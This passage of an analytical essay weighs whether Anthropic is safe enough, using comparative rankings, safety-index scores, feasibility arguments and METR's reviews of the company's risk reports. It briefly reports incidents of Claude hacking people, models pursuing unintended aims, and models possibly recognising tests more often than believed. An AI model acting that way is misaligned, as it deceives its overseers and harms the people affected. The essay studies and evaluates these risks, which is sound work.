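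Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer at the advocacy group Encode AI, wrote on October 19 that the company was "still not really engaging with the heart" of the issue. Two days later Dario Amodei replied with a list of nine decisions that had cost Anthropic commercially but made AI safer, as Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, reported. Mowshowitz sets out both lists. Calvin's also had nine items:

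- Anthropic has its own team designing computer chips.
- It has made deals for $500 billion of computing power.
- Claude now leads 26% of its AI development tasks.
- It spends heavily on computing to speed up AI research.
- The third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its main safety policy, gave up the commitment to slow or stop unilaterally if it couldn't give enough assurance about risk.
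- It was the first company to add a weaker "frontier compliance framework", which has no binding provisions on the use of models inside the company.
- It wrote to Congress that incidents in which Claude hacked people were due to a misconfiguration and weren't evidence of misaligned goals, and later walked this back.
- It commented that "you can't do safety from second place".
- It circulated the draft bill.

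Amodei's list includes Anthropic's support for SB 53, a California AI safety law, when regulation was unpopular, and its strict safeguards against biological weapons. He also lists that Anthropic clashed with the US Department of War, supported export controls, refused to sell to companies under Chinese control, and gave 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund. The clearest example is the delay of Mythos, a very capable model. Constantin reports that Anthropic had models of this class in February but did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against cyberattacks. Until then, only a small group of partners working on cyber defence could use them. Amodei thinks Anthropic probably lost much of a several-month lead by waiting.

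Amodei and Calvin were mostly comparing Anthropic with different hypothetical versions of itself. Amodei compared it with a more commercial Anthropic that would have released Mythos in the spring and kept quiet about SB 53, while Calvin compared it with a more careful one that would have kept its old commitments and proposed a stronger law. Their two lists are therefore compatible. In the four-option example, the present policy is better than one alternative and worse than another, and someone could compile a long, accurate list of evidence for either comparison.

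The exchange mentions rivals only in passing. Part of Calvin's complaint about the compliance framework is that Anthropic was the first company to have one. Amodei says rivals sometimes use Anthropic's strict biological safeguards as a selling point against it. Mowshowitz adds that OpenAI was dropping its support for export controls, a comparison Amodei had left out.

Amodei also says that the costly safety measures "far outweigh" the items on Calvin's list. That bears on whether Anthropic has done more good than harm over the year, but it doesn't show that Anthropic couldn't have done better. Suppose the lab in the example adopts the stricter policy but also lobbies against binding rules, which lowers its influence score from 6 to 4 and makes its scores (5, 4, 7). If w is above one third, this combination beats the present policy, so the lab could truthfully say that the improvement outweighs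 the lobbying. But the stricter policy without the lobbying is better still, whatever the weights. A good decision excuses a bad one only if the lab couldn't have made the first without the second.

Amodei makes this kind of argument when he says that many of the things Calvin criticises follow from the strategy of leading from the frontier. That is most plausible for the chips and the computing deals, since a lab that gave them up would probably fall behind. The disagreement there is about whether to be at the frontier at all, a comparison left unranked in the example. The argument is less plausible for the computing power Anthropic uses to speed up AI research, because a lab might be able to sell leading models while using less for that purpose. Amodei also calls all four of Calvin's business items ordinary business and says they predate *We Must Pace the Frontier*, his essay calling for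 slower development. That is a fair point about consistency, but it doesn't show that they were the best choices at the time.

Amodei defends the weakened commitments and the compliance framework as necessary for flexibility. The dispute here is between the present policy and a stricter one. Settling it would require knowing what Anthropic would have had to give up to keep the old commitment, and neither list contains much information about that.

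The letter to Congress, the remark about second place and the draft bill are the easiest items to separate from the rest of Anthropic's strategy, and Amodei agrees that the company could have handled them better. As Mowshowitz reads his reply, Amodei also thinks that the right number of errors isn't zero. That is reasonable, since a company that never makes mistakes isn't a feasible alternative. But this excuses a badly worded letter more than it excuses a bill, which a company drafts deliberately and can revise before sending out.

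The bill also bears on how much credit Anthropic deserves for its influence in Washington. Hashim notes that the company has long justified its place at the frontier partly by the influence it brings there. That influence improves safety only if the company uses it to argue for better rules than lawmakers would otherwise pass. Cimino replies that some members of Congress are reluctant to pass any law that doesn't also limit regulation, so a bill without such limits might fail. If so, the stronger bill would be a worse alternative than its provisions suggest.

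There are two reasons to be cautious about Amodei's own list. First, commercial cost is good evidence that a company is sincere, but it doesn't show how much a measure improves safety, since a cheap measure can do more good than an expensive one. Second, Mowshowitz thinks that in several cases other legitimate considerations forced Anthropic's decision. Where that is true, the company couldn't really have taken the more commercial course, and it deserves less credit for avoiding it.

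### Where the method fails

People who agree on all the scores may still disagree about how much each criterion should count. The case for the stricter policy depends on the example's equal split of the remaining weight between influence and research. Let a be the weight on low direct risk and b the weight on influence. The present policy then beats the stricter one whenever b > (1 + a)/2. If a is 0.2, influence needs a weight above 0.6, more than three times the weight on research. Someone who believes, as Amodei does, that a leading lab can pull the whole industry towards safety might accept that. If the critic accepts such weights as reasonable, neither policy beats the other under every reasonable weighting, so the two go unranked.

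The case against lobbying is much stronger. The present policy is at least as good as lobbying on every criterion and better on one, so lobbying can't rank higher, however the criteria are weighted.

The verdict also depends on the limits of the range. If the highest reasonable weight on direct risk were 0.5 instead of 0.6, the stricter policy would beat staying behind at every weight in the range and would be optimal. If the lowest were 0.4 instead of 0.2, staying behind would beat the present policy at every weight. A critic can therefore get a more decisive verdict by narrowing the range without saying so, and a defender can avoid one by widening it. Both ought to state and justify their limits before they calculate the totals.

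Some objections can't be expressed as weights. Sen observes that preferences may depend on how a choice comes about, including who makes it. Someone might hold that a company must not build a technology it considers catastrophically dangerous, even if a less careful company would otherwise build it. For that person, no amount of influence makes up for the direct risk, and averaging the scores misrepresents the objection.

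Weak evidence is a bigger problem in practice, especially when judging a lab's influence. Amodei's main evidence for the race to the top comes from recruitment. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes asking people who accept a job because of some responsible practice to say so to the companies they turned down, and reports that those companies then almost always become much more interested in the practice. This mechanism is plausible, and Amodei is well placed to see it, but he also has a stake in the conclusion, and a company can become interested in a practice without adopting it. Rivals that do adopt it may be responding to new laws or to incidents of their own.

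One way to handle doubtful scores is to treat them like the weights and keep only the rankings that hold for every plausible score. Suppose nobody knows whether a stricter policy would leave the lab with an influence score of 6 or only 4. If it is 4, the present policy scores higher when w is 0.2 (5.8 to 5.4), but the stricter policy scores higher when w is 0.6 (5.2 to 4.4). Neither policy then ranks higher in every plausible case, and only better evidence or a narrower range of weights would restore the ranking.

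Another way is to use probabilities. Estlund (2016), in *Just and Juster*, writes of pursuing "expected justice", which for a lab would mean multiplying the score of each possible result by its chance and adding these up. If the stricter policy is equally likely to end with an influence score of 8, because rivals copy it, or 4, because they ignore it, its expected score is 6, as in the table. This helps only if people roughly agree on the chances, since someone who is sure that rivals will ignore the policy would give it a 4.

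The evidence about staying behind is just as thin. The remark that "you can't do safety from second place" suggests that a trailing lab has no influence, but Amodei says in a footnote that the race to the top still works "to some extent" for a company that isn't leading. If staying behind scored 5 for influence instead of 3, it would beat the lobbying option under all the admitted weights. To beat the present policy under all of them, it would need more than 6, close to the 7 that the lab has as a leader. Amodei also admits that being ahead speeds up the whole field. None of the three criteria clearly covers this drawback of leading, and a critic who added a fourth for it might find that staying behind does considerably better.

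Finally, the list of alternatives may be incomplete. Anthropic's "calculated bet" compares taking part at the frontier with standing aside. If the lab in the example could choose only between its present policy and staying behind, both would be maximal, and nobody could fault its choice without adding the stricter policy to the list. Critics who treat an immediate halt as the only alternative also leave out the stricter policy, so the lab can answer them by explaining why it shouldn't halt, without defending its choice against that policy.

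Critics can fault a lab from a short list of alternatives, provided one of them was better and really was feasible. Adding more options to the list wouldn't change that verdict, since the better option would still be there. A lab that wants to show its choice was maximal, meaning that no feasible option was better, has to show that it looked hard for alternatives, because the next one suggested might be better.

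## When the best available lab is not good enough

A lab can choose the best option open to it, beat all its rivals, and still be too dangerous. Suppose a remote town has two surgeons, and in a routine operation one loses 20% of patients and the other loses 30%. The first is the better surgeon, but a patient who can wait for someone else should avoid them both.

Sen's contrast between transcendental and comparative theories leaves out the judgment that the best available option is not good enough. If a town has two surgeons, a transcendental theory would describe the perfect surgeon, and a comparative one would rank the two. Judging that neither is good enough requires a minimum standard, which might be a death rate of 1% rather than zero.

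### What a pass mark adds to a ranking

"Perfect" is a threshold verdict with the highest possible threshold. Threshold verdicts therefore share a weakness that Sen found in transcendental theories. They don't distinguish between better and worse options below the threshold. If the pass mark on the *AI Safety Index* were 3.0, Anthropic with 2.66 and Mistral with 0.33 would both fail. A critic who used only the pass mark couldn't tell Mistral that reaching 2.0 would be worthwhile.

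Sen could also object that nobody needs thresholds. The patient is comparing an operation now with waiting, so "not good enough" just means "worse than waiting". This is a good account of one decision by someone who knows the alternatives, but it is less help to a regulator, who has to write a rule before knowing what each company's options will be. It also misses a common complaint about risk. Someone who lives beside a chemical plant may say that the plant is too dangerous to be there, even if closing it would do the town more harm than good. That is a claim about what the company owes its neighbours, and adding up harms and benefits doesn't answer it.

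In the 1950s, the economist Herbert Simon gave the best-known account of choosing by threshold, which he called "satisficing". A person selling a house, for example, sets a price and accepts the first offer that reaches it, without holding out for the best offer. If no offers come, the seller lowers the price. That is sensible when selling a house, but critics of AI companies shouldn't do the same. If they lower their standard until some company meets it, "good enough" will just mean "best available".

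### When the leader fails

As before, lab x is good enough if its score s(x) is at least t. It is the best of a set of labs S if s(x) ≥ s(y) for every lab y in S. The first condition depends only on x's score and t, and the second only on how x's score compares with the scores of the labs in S, so a lab can meet either condition without meeting the other.

However, if any lab in S reaches t, the highest-scoring lab must reach it too, so if the best lab isn't good enough, none of them is.

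The Future of Life Institute published these overall results in July 2026. The last column gives the grades from its previous index, in winter 2025.

| Rank | Company | Score | Grade | Previous grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ |
| 2 | OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ |
| 3 | Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C |
| 4 | Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D |
| 5 | Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D |
| 6 | Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D- |
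| 7 | xAI | 0.65 | F | D |
| 8 | DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D |
| 9 | Mistral | 0.33 | F | none |

Anyone who accepts this ranking as a measure of safety and thinks Anthropic isn't safe enough has to conclude that the other eight labs aren't either. *The MisAnthropic Statement* seems to accept that conclusion. Its introduction describes "Anthropic and its rivals" as racing to build superintelligence, and singles out Anthropic because only Anthropic presents itself as an AI safety company.

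The ranks also don't show whether the grades themselves rose or fell. OpenAI's grade fell from C+ to C, but it stayed in the top three. If every company had dropped by the same amount, the order wouldn't have changed.

For the same reason, harsh reviewers distort a pass-or-fail verdict more than a ranking. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long pushed for aggressive action on catastrophic risk, and that several of its reviewers have serious concerns about advanced AI. If they took half a point off every company's score, more companies would fail but Anthropic would still be first. Mistral told Axios that the institute's approach penalises companies that let customers download and adapt their models. If that is right, the ranking is wrong as well.

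When the standard has several parts, the best lab can also fail it while a lower-ranked lab passes. In the earlier example, lab A, with 9 for security and 3 for candour, had a higher total than lab B, with 6 and 5. But if a lab must score at least 4 on each measure to be good enough, lab A fails and lab B passes.

### How much a better lab is worth

Even a correct ranking doesn't show how much is at stake in choosing the better lab. That depends on how safety effort affects the outcome. Let s be a lab's safety effort, from 0 to 1, and let p be the chance that its AI causes no catastrophe. One simple possibility is a straight line, p = s. Another is a steep S-shaped curve,

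p = 1/(1 + exp(−20(s − 0.8))).

Here 20 sets the steepness, and 0.8 is the midpoint, where the chance of success is 50%.

| Safety effort s | Straight line | Steep curve |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 30% | 0.005% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.25% |
| 0.7 | 70% | 12% |
| 0.8 | 80% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 90% | 88% |

More effort is better in both columns, so the labs rank in the same order. But moving from 0.3 to 0.5 adds 20 percentage points on the line and only about a quarter of a percentage point on the curve. An engineer who left the 0.3 lab for the 0.5 lab would be right about which was safer, but on the curve the difference would hardly matter.

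Someone who believes in the steep curve should therefore care most about whether a lab can get near 0.9, since going from 0.7 to 0.9 adds 76 points. The early steps are worth taking if they lead to the later ones, but a lab that stops at 0.5 has gained almost nothing. On the line, no threshold is obvious, because each extra bit of effort is worth the same as the last.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, rejected this kind of curve in February 2026. He wrote that he doesn't model the situation as one where companies must either adopt dramatically better safety measures than anyone is on track for or face near-certain disaster. He aims to reduce risk at the margin, getting as much safety as possible for each unit of pain to the business. He worries that burdensome rules with small benefits will lead staff to follow the letter and not the spirit,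 and will turn people against safety policies in general. Taking the easiest safety gains first is the right approach on the straight line, but on the steep curve a company could take every easy gain, reach 0.5, and still be almost certain to fail.

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute hold a view much closer to the one Karnofsky rejects. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) argue that if anyone builds superintelligent AI with anything like current methods, the expected outcome is human extinction. They think a sufficiently aggressive policy response could still prevent it. They put every existing lab on the flat part at the bottom of the example's curve, where differences between labs matter little.

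Nobody can measure the curve directly, since that would take many attempts at building superintelligence. Part of this dispute may be about where the curve is steep rather than whether it has a steep part. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, posting as evhub, reproduces a graph by Chris Olah that shows different levels of difficulty the problem might have. Hubinger thinks most current language models are pretty well aligned but is still very worried about future ones, so the good behaviour of today's models may not reveal how hard the problem will get.

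We can represent the difficulty by replacing 0.8 in the formula with an unknown midpoint m. Suppose someone is certain that the curve is steep but has no idea where, and treats every m between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Averaging over m gives a chance of success of

(1/20) × ln[(1 + exp(20s))/(1 + exp(20(s − 1)))],

which is 30% at s = 0.3 and 50% at s = 0.5. This is almost exactly the straight line. So Karnofsky's approach can make sense even if success really does depend on crossing a cliff edge, provided nobody knows where the edge is. To dismiss the differences between labs, a pessimist has to be confident that the edge is out of reach.

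That confidence has to be very high. If someone is 90% sure that the midpoint is 0.8 and gives the other 10% to a midpoint of 0.4, moving from 0.3 to 0.5 raises their estimate of the chance of success from about 1.2% to 9.0%. Nearly all of the gain comes from the possibility that the problem is easier than it looks. That gain is a good reason to prefer the better lab, but a 9% chance of avoiding catastrophe isn't good enough.

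Mowshowitz combines the two judgments in much this way, calling Anthropic's safety culture relatively strong but still inadequate. He adds that people's opinions of the company depend on which parts they care about most and what they think would be sufficient. People who disagree about what would be sufficient may agree about Anthropic's conduct but disagree about m.

The example makes an important simplification by assuming that the outcome depends only on a lab's own effort, when a careless rival could cause the catastrophe instead.

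### What the signatories were judging

The MisAnthropic signatories' charge that Anthropic has weakened its safety pledges compares the company with its own past. A company that weakens excellent policies may still have adequate ones, just as a company that strengthens terrible policies may still have bad ones, so the direction of change doesn't show whether its policies are good enough. The signatories' charge that Anthropic is racing to build self-improving AI better supports the conclusion. Most people wouldn't call a company safe if it says a technology could escape human control and builds it without a reliable way to control it.

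The signatories worry about a lab gaining too much power as well as about accidents. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, said in a statement quoted by Constantin that they disagree on almost everything but all see the danger in "a company that convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good". "Not a safe AI company" therefore covers at least two standards, and a lab that met one by controlling its models perfectly could still fail the other by becoming too powerful.

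The list of signatories is evidence that the worry is widespread. It includes the moral philosophers Jeff McMahan and Peter Railton and several winners of the Fields Medal in mathematics. But their expertise doesn't extend to measuring the risk from a language model, and the statement gives Anthropic no target. An improvement to 3.5 on the index scale would satisfy a signatory whose threshold were 3.0 but not one whose threshold were 4.0.

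*Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (Center for AI Safety, 2026) may not have been meant to set a target. It says it is challenging the gap between the company's safety branding and its conduct. It was published the day before a share offering that raised more than $81 billion, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks. Showing investors that the branding is misleading only requires showing that Anthropic falls short of what an ordinary person would take "safety company" to mean.

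### Low risk and weak evidence

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reached a more mixed verdict in October 2026 when it reviewed Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic had rated the risk from misalignment, meaning that models pursue aims their developers didn't intend, as low. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic harm, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They found the report far from adequate to confidently rule out misalignment, and doubted that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

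These findings are compatible, because one is about the risk and the other is about the evidence. A house can have sound wiring and a worthless inspection certificate. The doubt about Anthropic's methods is the more serious part of the criticism, as some invented numbers can show. Suppose a reader starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that a company's risk is high. Low-risk companies report "low" 95% of the time, but high-risk ones also report "low" 80% of the time. By Bayes' theorem, a report of "low" reduces the reader's 10% to

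(0.1 × 0.8)/(0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.95) ≈ 8.6%.

If high-risk companies reported "low" only 10% of the time, the same report would reduce it to about 1.2%.

Anthropic calls hidden, severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere "very unlikely", but its case may have a weakness of this kind. It gives four supporting arguments and says that each alone makes the problem only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they can make a strong case if they are independent. If the odds start out even and each argument divides them by four, one argument leaves a 20% chance of misalignment, while four independent ones leave about 0.4%. But if all four have the same flaw, together they may be worth little more than one. One possible shared flaw, which Anthropic lists among the limitations it acknowledges, is that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

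Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could veto publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and they say its feedback didn't change their conclusions. They were auditing an argument, so they could say it was weak, but they had little independent evidence about whether the risk was higher or lower than Anthropic thought.

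A company can improve its evidence, for example by rewriting a report to fix a bad argument, without making any model safer. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion about the risks of AI automating research. METR then published an updated review that took account of changes it expected Anthropic to make to the text.

The word "low" can also hide changes. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on the same document, points out that the company's rating of misalignment risk had risen from "very low" to "low" since February. If "low" is good enough, both ratings pass, so a reader who checked only whether the company passed would miss the increase.

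When the evidence is weak, the verdict depends on who bears the burden of proof. Karnofsky describes a grey zone in which a risk can't be shown to be either low or high. In May 2025, Anthropic introduced stricter protections because it could no longer make a good enough case that the relevant risk was low. More than nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A critic who wants proof of safety and a defender who wants proof of danger could agree on every fact in such a case and still reach opposite verdicts. A threshold for judging a lab therefore has to specify who must prove what, as well as a level of risk.

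### Where a threshold could come from

The law is one possible source of a standard for labs. California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks, but it lets them decide how much risk is acceptable. Legislators also settle for what they can pass. In the reply that Mowshowitz reprinted, Amodei says Anthropic argued for a stronger version of SB 53 than the one that passed. So by the company's own account, it is reasonable to ask more of it than obeying that law.

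Courts sometimes require more care than is usual in an industry. In the *T.J. Hooper* case, two tugboats lost their barges in a storm in 1928 because they had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the American judge Learned Hand held these owners liable, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution. Under that rule, an AI company couldn't defend itself just by showing that it was as careful as its competitors.

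Other dangerous industries have numerical limits. Britain's Health and Safety Executive treats a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year as roughly the most that an industrial activity may impose on a member of the public, and 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between those levels, companies must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. The system combines a threshold with a comparison, since a plant below the upper limit still breaks the rules if its owners turn down an affordable improvement.

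AI does badly by this standard if the pessimistic estimates are even roughly right. Bensinger and colleagues quote the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who called a 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity within 20 years a reasonable number. Spread evenly over those years, that risk is about 0.5% a year, more than 50 times the British limit. A company responsible for a tenth of that risk would still be at about five times the limit.

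Borrowing such a limit raises two difficulties. The British figures concern absolute risk, the danger that an activity itself poses, while Anthropic's policy also considers marginal risk, the danger a developer adds to what others would pose anyway. The larger difficulty is measurement. Engineers can estimate how often a valve fails from thousands of valves, but Ajeya Cotra, who works on METR's investigations, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. She thinks durably reducing the risk to an acceptable level will probably require shared technical standards, enforced across the industry and internationally. But people don't yet agree on how large the risk is now, what companies are doing about it, or how well those efforts work.

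Cotra proposes that companies and outside investigators publish much more of their evidence. Scientists outside the companies could then help write the standards. They would suffer from a catastrophe like everyone else but would gain much less than the companies from going fast, so they would probably trade safety against speed differently. This wouldn't produce a threshold in time for anyone who has to judge a lab this year, but later judgments would depend less on trusting the judge.

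Critics can also hold a company to its own claims, as Nate Soares, posting as So8res (2026), does in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*. He says he is not sure whether it is moral to build a technology that threatens everyone's life because you can do it more safely than the competition. But he argues that anyone who takes on that responsibility also has to do everything in their power to change the circumstances. He faults Amodei for being evasive when Anderson Cooper asked him in a television interview in September whether AI could kill all humans. Soares says the closest Amodei came to answering was to say that the chance of things going wrong was "not all that high".

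A company can't easily call it unfair to be judged by its own promises, but this standard measures consistency better than safety. A company that promises nothing has no promises to break, so critics who used only this standard would be easiest on the companies that promised least.

Anthropic's formal thresholds are more specific than its leaders' speeches, but the company can change them. Between February and August it updated two of them, for the automation of AI research and for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons. Outsiders may also disagree about whether a model has crossed one. METR had much greater access to company data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. It agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early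 warning threshold for automated research.

A company that sets its own threshold also has a reason not to notice when it has crossed that threshold. Karnofsky says that Anthropic's old policy would have called for protections against state-backed hackers that the company could not plausibly have achieved in time without pausing development, perhaps for years, or doing something with a similar effect. He also felt that this was putting distorting pressure on the company's risk assessments. He takes this as a reason for more flexible commitments, but it is at least as good a reason to let someone else decide whether the company has met its commitments.

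### Whether a threshold depends on an ideal

A threshold doesn't have to be derived from an ideal, even when the ideal is known. American drinking-water rules include both. For arsenic, the Environmental Protection Agency's goal is zero and its legal limit is 10 parts per billion. The agency judged that water suppliers could feasibly reach 3, but chose 10 because it thought the benefits of going lower didn't justify the cost. Everyone involved could agree that zero was ideal without being any closer to choosing between 3 and 10. Similarly, Karnofsky and Soares can both regard no risk of catastrophe as ideal and still disagree about what a lab may do.

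Some thresholds do depend on a fuller ideal. For example, a critic might say that a lab is good enough only if it is as careful as it would be in a world where every company and government did its part. Applying that standard requires working out what labs would do under full compliance, which is ideal theory in Rawls's sense. The British limit doesn't require this, because it depends on judgments about how much danger a business may impose on people, and people can make those judgments in a world where many businesses behave badly.

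The difference affects which excuses a lab can offer. If the threshold comes from an imagined world of full compliance, a lab can fairly reply that its rivals aren't complying and that it would be more careful if they were. That reply is much weaker if the threshold is a limit on the danger to bystanders, because someone living next to a chemical plant is no safer when the plant down the road is more dangerous.

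## Which alternatives count as feasible

Labs often answer critics by saying they couldn't have done what the critics want. If that is true, the critics have compared the lab with something that was never an option. In the four-option example, the lab was at fault because it had passed up the stricter policy. If it could persuade people that the stricter policy was impossible, no remaining option would be clearly better than what it did. So whoever draws up the list can strongly influence the verdict. A lab will be tempted to leave off options it dislikes, and a critic may add some that nobody could carry out.

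### Demsetz and the nirvana approach

The economist Kenneth Arrow had argued that free markets invest too little in invention. In 1969 the American economist Harold Demsetz replied that much economics of this sort compares a real, imperfect institution with an ideal one, and he called this the "nirvana approach". He wanted economists to compare real institutions with each other, which means accepting, as the blog Conversable Economist (2021) puts it, that all the choices will be flawed in one way or another.

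The Fraser Institute's *The Nirvana Approach* (2023) opens with a passage in which Demsetz argues that the nirvana approach makes three fallacies more likely: "the grass is always greener", "the free lunch" and "people could be different". Critics of AI companies can commit all three. They commit the first if they find fault with private labs and conclude that governments should build AI instead, without asking how real governments would do it. They commit the second if they expect a lab to delay every release without losing income or influence, and the third if their plan works only when every rival voluntarily gives up its lead.

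This is good advice, but it needs a test of which alternatives are feasible. Existing institutions are, but a critic who compared labs only with those could never recommend anything new. Anthropic promised in September 2026 to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, and the evaluators had started by November. A critic who asked for this in August would have been asking for something feasible that Anthropic didn't yet have.

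### "Won't" and "can't"

The philosopher David Estlund argues against the opposite mistake of rejecting a standard because people won't meet it. In *Precis of Utopophobia*, Estlund (2020) grants that "ought" implies "can", so nobody has a duty to do what they can't do. But the fact that people won't do something doesn't mean they can't. Estlund isn't going to dance like a chicken during a lecture, though he easily could.

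Estlund's harder case is Bill, who dumps his rubbish because he is too selfish to bring himself to take it to the kerb. Bill has no phobia or illness, and taking out the rubbish would be easy if he tried. Estlund thinks it would be silly for Bill to claim that his selfishness releases him from the duty. Estlund then imagines other people queuing behind Bill with the same excuse. The same answer applies to each of them, so nobody would be excused even if the queue included every human being.

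When a company says that commercial pressure makes it impossible to slow down, it may only mean that its directors don't want to lose money. In that case it is like Bill, whose selfishness doesn't excuse him, and it isn't excused by the fact that any other company would do the same. As Estlund wrote in an earlier article, *Human Nature and the Limits (If Any) of Political Philosophy*, if people won't meet a standard, the fault might lie in their behaviour rather than in the standard.

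Estlund and Demsetz disagree less than they seem to. Demsetz was writing about the choice between institutions, while Estlund says he is defending standards of justice, not practical proposals. Estlund's example of Professor Procrastinate shows how the right practical proposal can differ from what a standard requires. The professor ought to accept a book review and write it. But he won't write it even if he accepts, so he arguably ought to decline, because accepting would only make things worse. He is still at fault, since he could have accepted and written the review.

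Similarly, if a lab would break a promise to halt at some level of danger, perhaps it shouldn't make the promise, even though it ought to make it and keep it. That gives some support to Karnofsky's preference for achievable goals, but it doesn't excuse a lab for failing to do something it could have done.

David Wiens objects to Estlund in *Motivational limitations on the demands of justice*, arguing that weak motivation can limit what justice demands of someone who has made a good-faith effort to overcome it. This seems fair to a person who has struggled for years against a bad habit, but it excuses a company less easily. Directors who know that they tend to give in to commercial pressure can give an outside body the power to block a release, and a company that hasn't tried anything like this hasn't made much of an effort.

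### Feasible for whom, and by when?

Gilabert and Lawford-Smith's *Political Feasibility* proposes two tests of feasibility. The first rules out any option that conflicts with a hard constraint, such as a law of logic or nature. The second compares the remaining options by how likely they are to succeed if the agent tries. Soft constraints, such as the economic system, political institutions and culture, lower an option's chance of success but don't rule it out.

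Lawford-Smith, in *Understanding Political Feasibility*, writes the degree of feasibility of an outcome O as

SF(O) = P(O | max A),

where max A is the action that gives O its best chance. She thinks this is more useful in politics than a simple yes or no, because a very good outcome can be worth pursuing even if it probably won't come about.

The formula assumes that the agent tries. Suppose a lab would have a 90% chance of completing a strict testing programme if it tried, but has only a 5% chance of trying. A forecaster should put the chance that the programme happens at 0.05 × 0.9 = 4.5%, but someone judging the lab should count the programme as 90% feasible.

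Lawford-Smith counts other people's motivation as a soft constraint, part of the circumstances in which an agent acts, but doesn't count the agent's own motivation as a constraint at all. This is a good way to decide where Demsetz's view applies and where Estlund's does. A critic of Anthropic may assume that Anthropic could be different, but shouldn't assume the same of OpenAI.

Which alternatives are feasible therefore depends on who is being judged. A chief executive who wants to pause, but whose board would replace them for it, faces a real constraint. The board doesn't face that constraint, and the company as a whole can't use its own board as an excuse. A critic who says that "Anthropic" could have done something is judging the company, and might have to judge its employees more gently.

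Feasibility also depends on the date. Lawford-Smith can't speak Portuguese now, but she can enrol in a class and learn to speak it later. When a lab truthfully says it can't do something now, a critic can still ask whether it could have prepared last year and whether it is preparing for next year. A company can't fully excuse itself with a constraint it helped create, such as a race it sped up or a law it lobbied to weaken.

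Critics, in turn, have to be careful about combining options, because several actions may each be feasible although nobody could do them all, as Hamlin (2017) points out in *Feasibility Four Ways*. A lab might be able to afford any one of ten precautions but not all ten. Precautions can also interfere with one another. Giving outside evaluators the same access as employees makes a lab's promises easier to check, but it also means more people could leak its secrets. A critic who combines the best security from one company with the best openness from another may therefore be describing a lab that nobody could run.

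These tests give different results for four things that people ask of AI companies:

| Option | For one company | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Security against the best-resourced states | Impossible for now | Missing technology and government help |
| A pause by one company | Possible but costly | Rivals carry on |
| A pause by all leading companies | Possible only jointly | Each company's choice depends on the others |
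| A public campaign for binding limits | Possible, so merely unwanted if it doesn't happen | The company's own willingness |

### Security that nobody has yet

In 2024, the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, set out five levels of security against the theft of AI models. The highest is meant to withstand top-priority operations by the states with the most capable hackers. RAND said that level was not currently possible and expected that reaching it would require help from national security agencies.

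If RAND is right, this is a hard constraint at present, so nobody can fairly blame a lab for lacking such security today. But the goal is still relevant. Hamlin gives the example of a disease for which nobody has found a vaccine. Eradicating it is infeasible for now, but if a vaccine might be found, the goal of eradication is a good reason to fund the research. Likewise, a lab that did no work on stronger security, and didn't ask any government for help, would be failing to do something it could do.

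The bigger problem for labs is that they don't have to train models they can't protect. Protecting a model from every state may be impossible, but any company can hold off on building a model that would be catastrophic in the wrong hands until it can keep that model secure. If adequate security isn't available, a lab is excused for not having it, but not for building the model anyway. To justify going ahead, the lab has to argue that holding back would be too great a sacrifice or would do more harm than good.

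### Stopping alone

No hard constraint prevents a company from pausing. Anthropic kept Mythos from general release for months, and Amodei writes that the company would stop if it came to believe that AI can't be built safely. So when he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", he must mean that the world as a whole can't stop, not that Anthropic can't.

Amodei gives three reasons for that claim: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes it can be built safely. The last two are reasons not to want a pause, but they don't affect whether one is possible. The first affects feasibility only if those states would refuse to join a pause.

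The case against one company pausing alone is better put in terms of what it would lose. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, says that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety because "the cost of falling behind is too high". Benton means this as criticism, but it also explains what the companies fear. A company that fell behind would lose customers and staff, and with them much of the influence that is supposed to justify its being at the frontier.

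A lone pause might also achieve little. CA23, a writer on the forum LessWrong, thinks Anthropic's real strategy is to race to the most capable AI it can control, then pause and use its lead for alignment research. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (2026), CA23 expects that lead to be less than a month. If so, and if rivals carried on at the same speed, a year-long pause would leave Anthropic behind for more than eleven months of that year.

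The pause is therefore easy to carry out, but its goal, more time before anyone builds something dangerous, is much less feasible. Amodei himself says that being ahead accelerates the field, so rivals might slow down a little without a leader to chase, but nobody knows how much difference that would make.

### Stopping together

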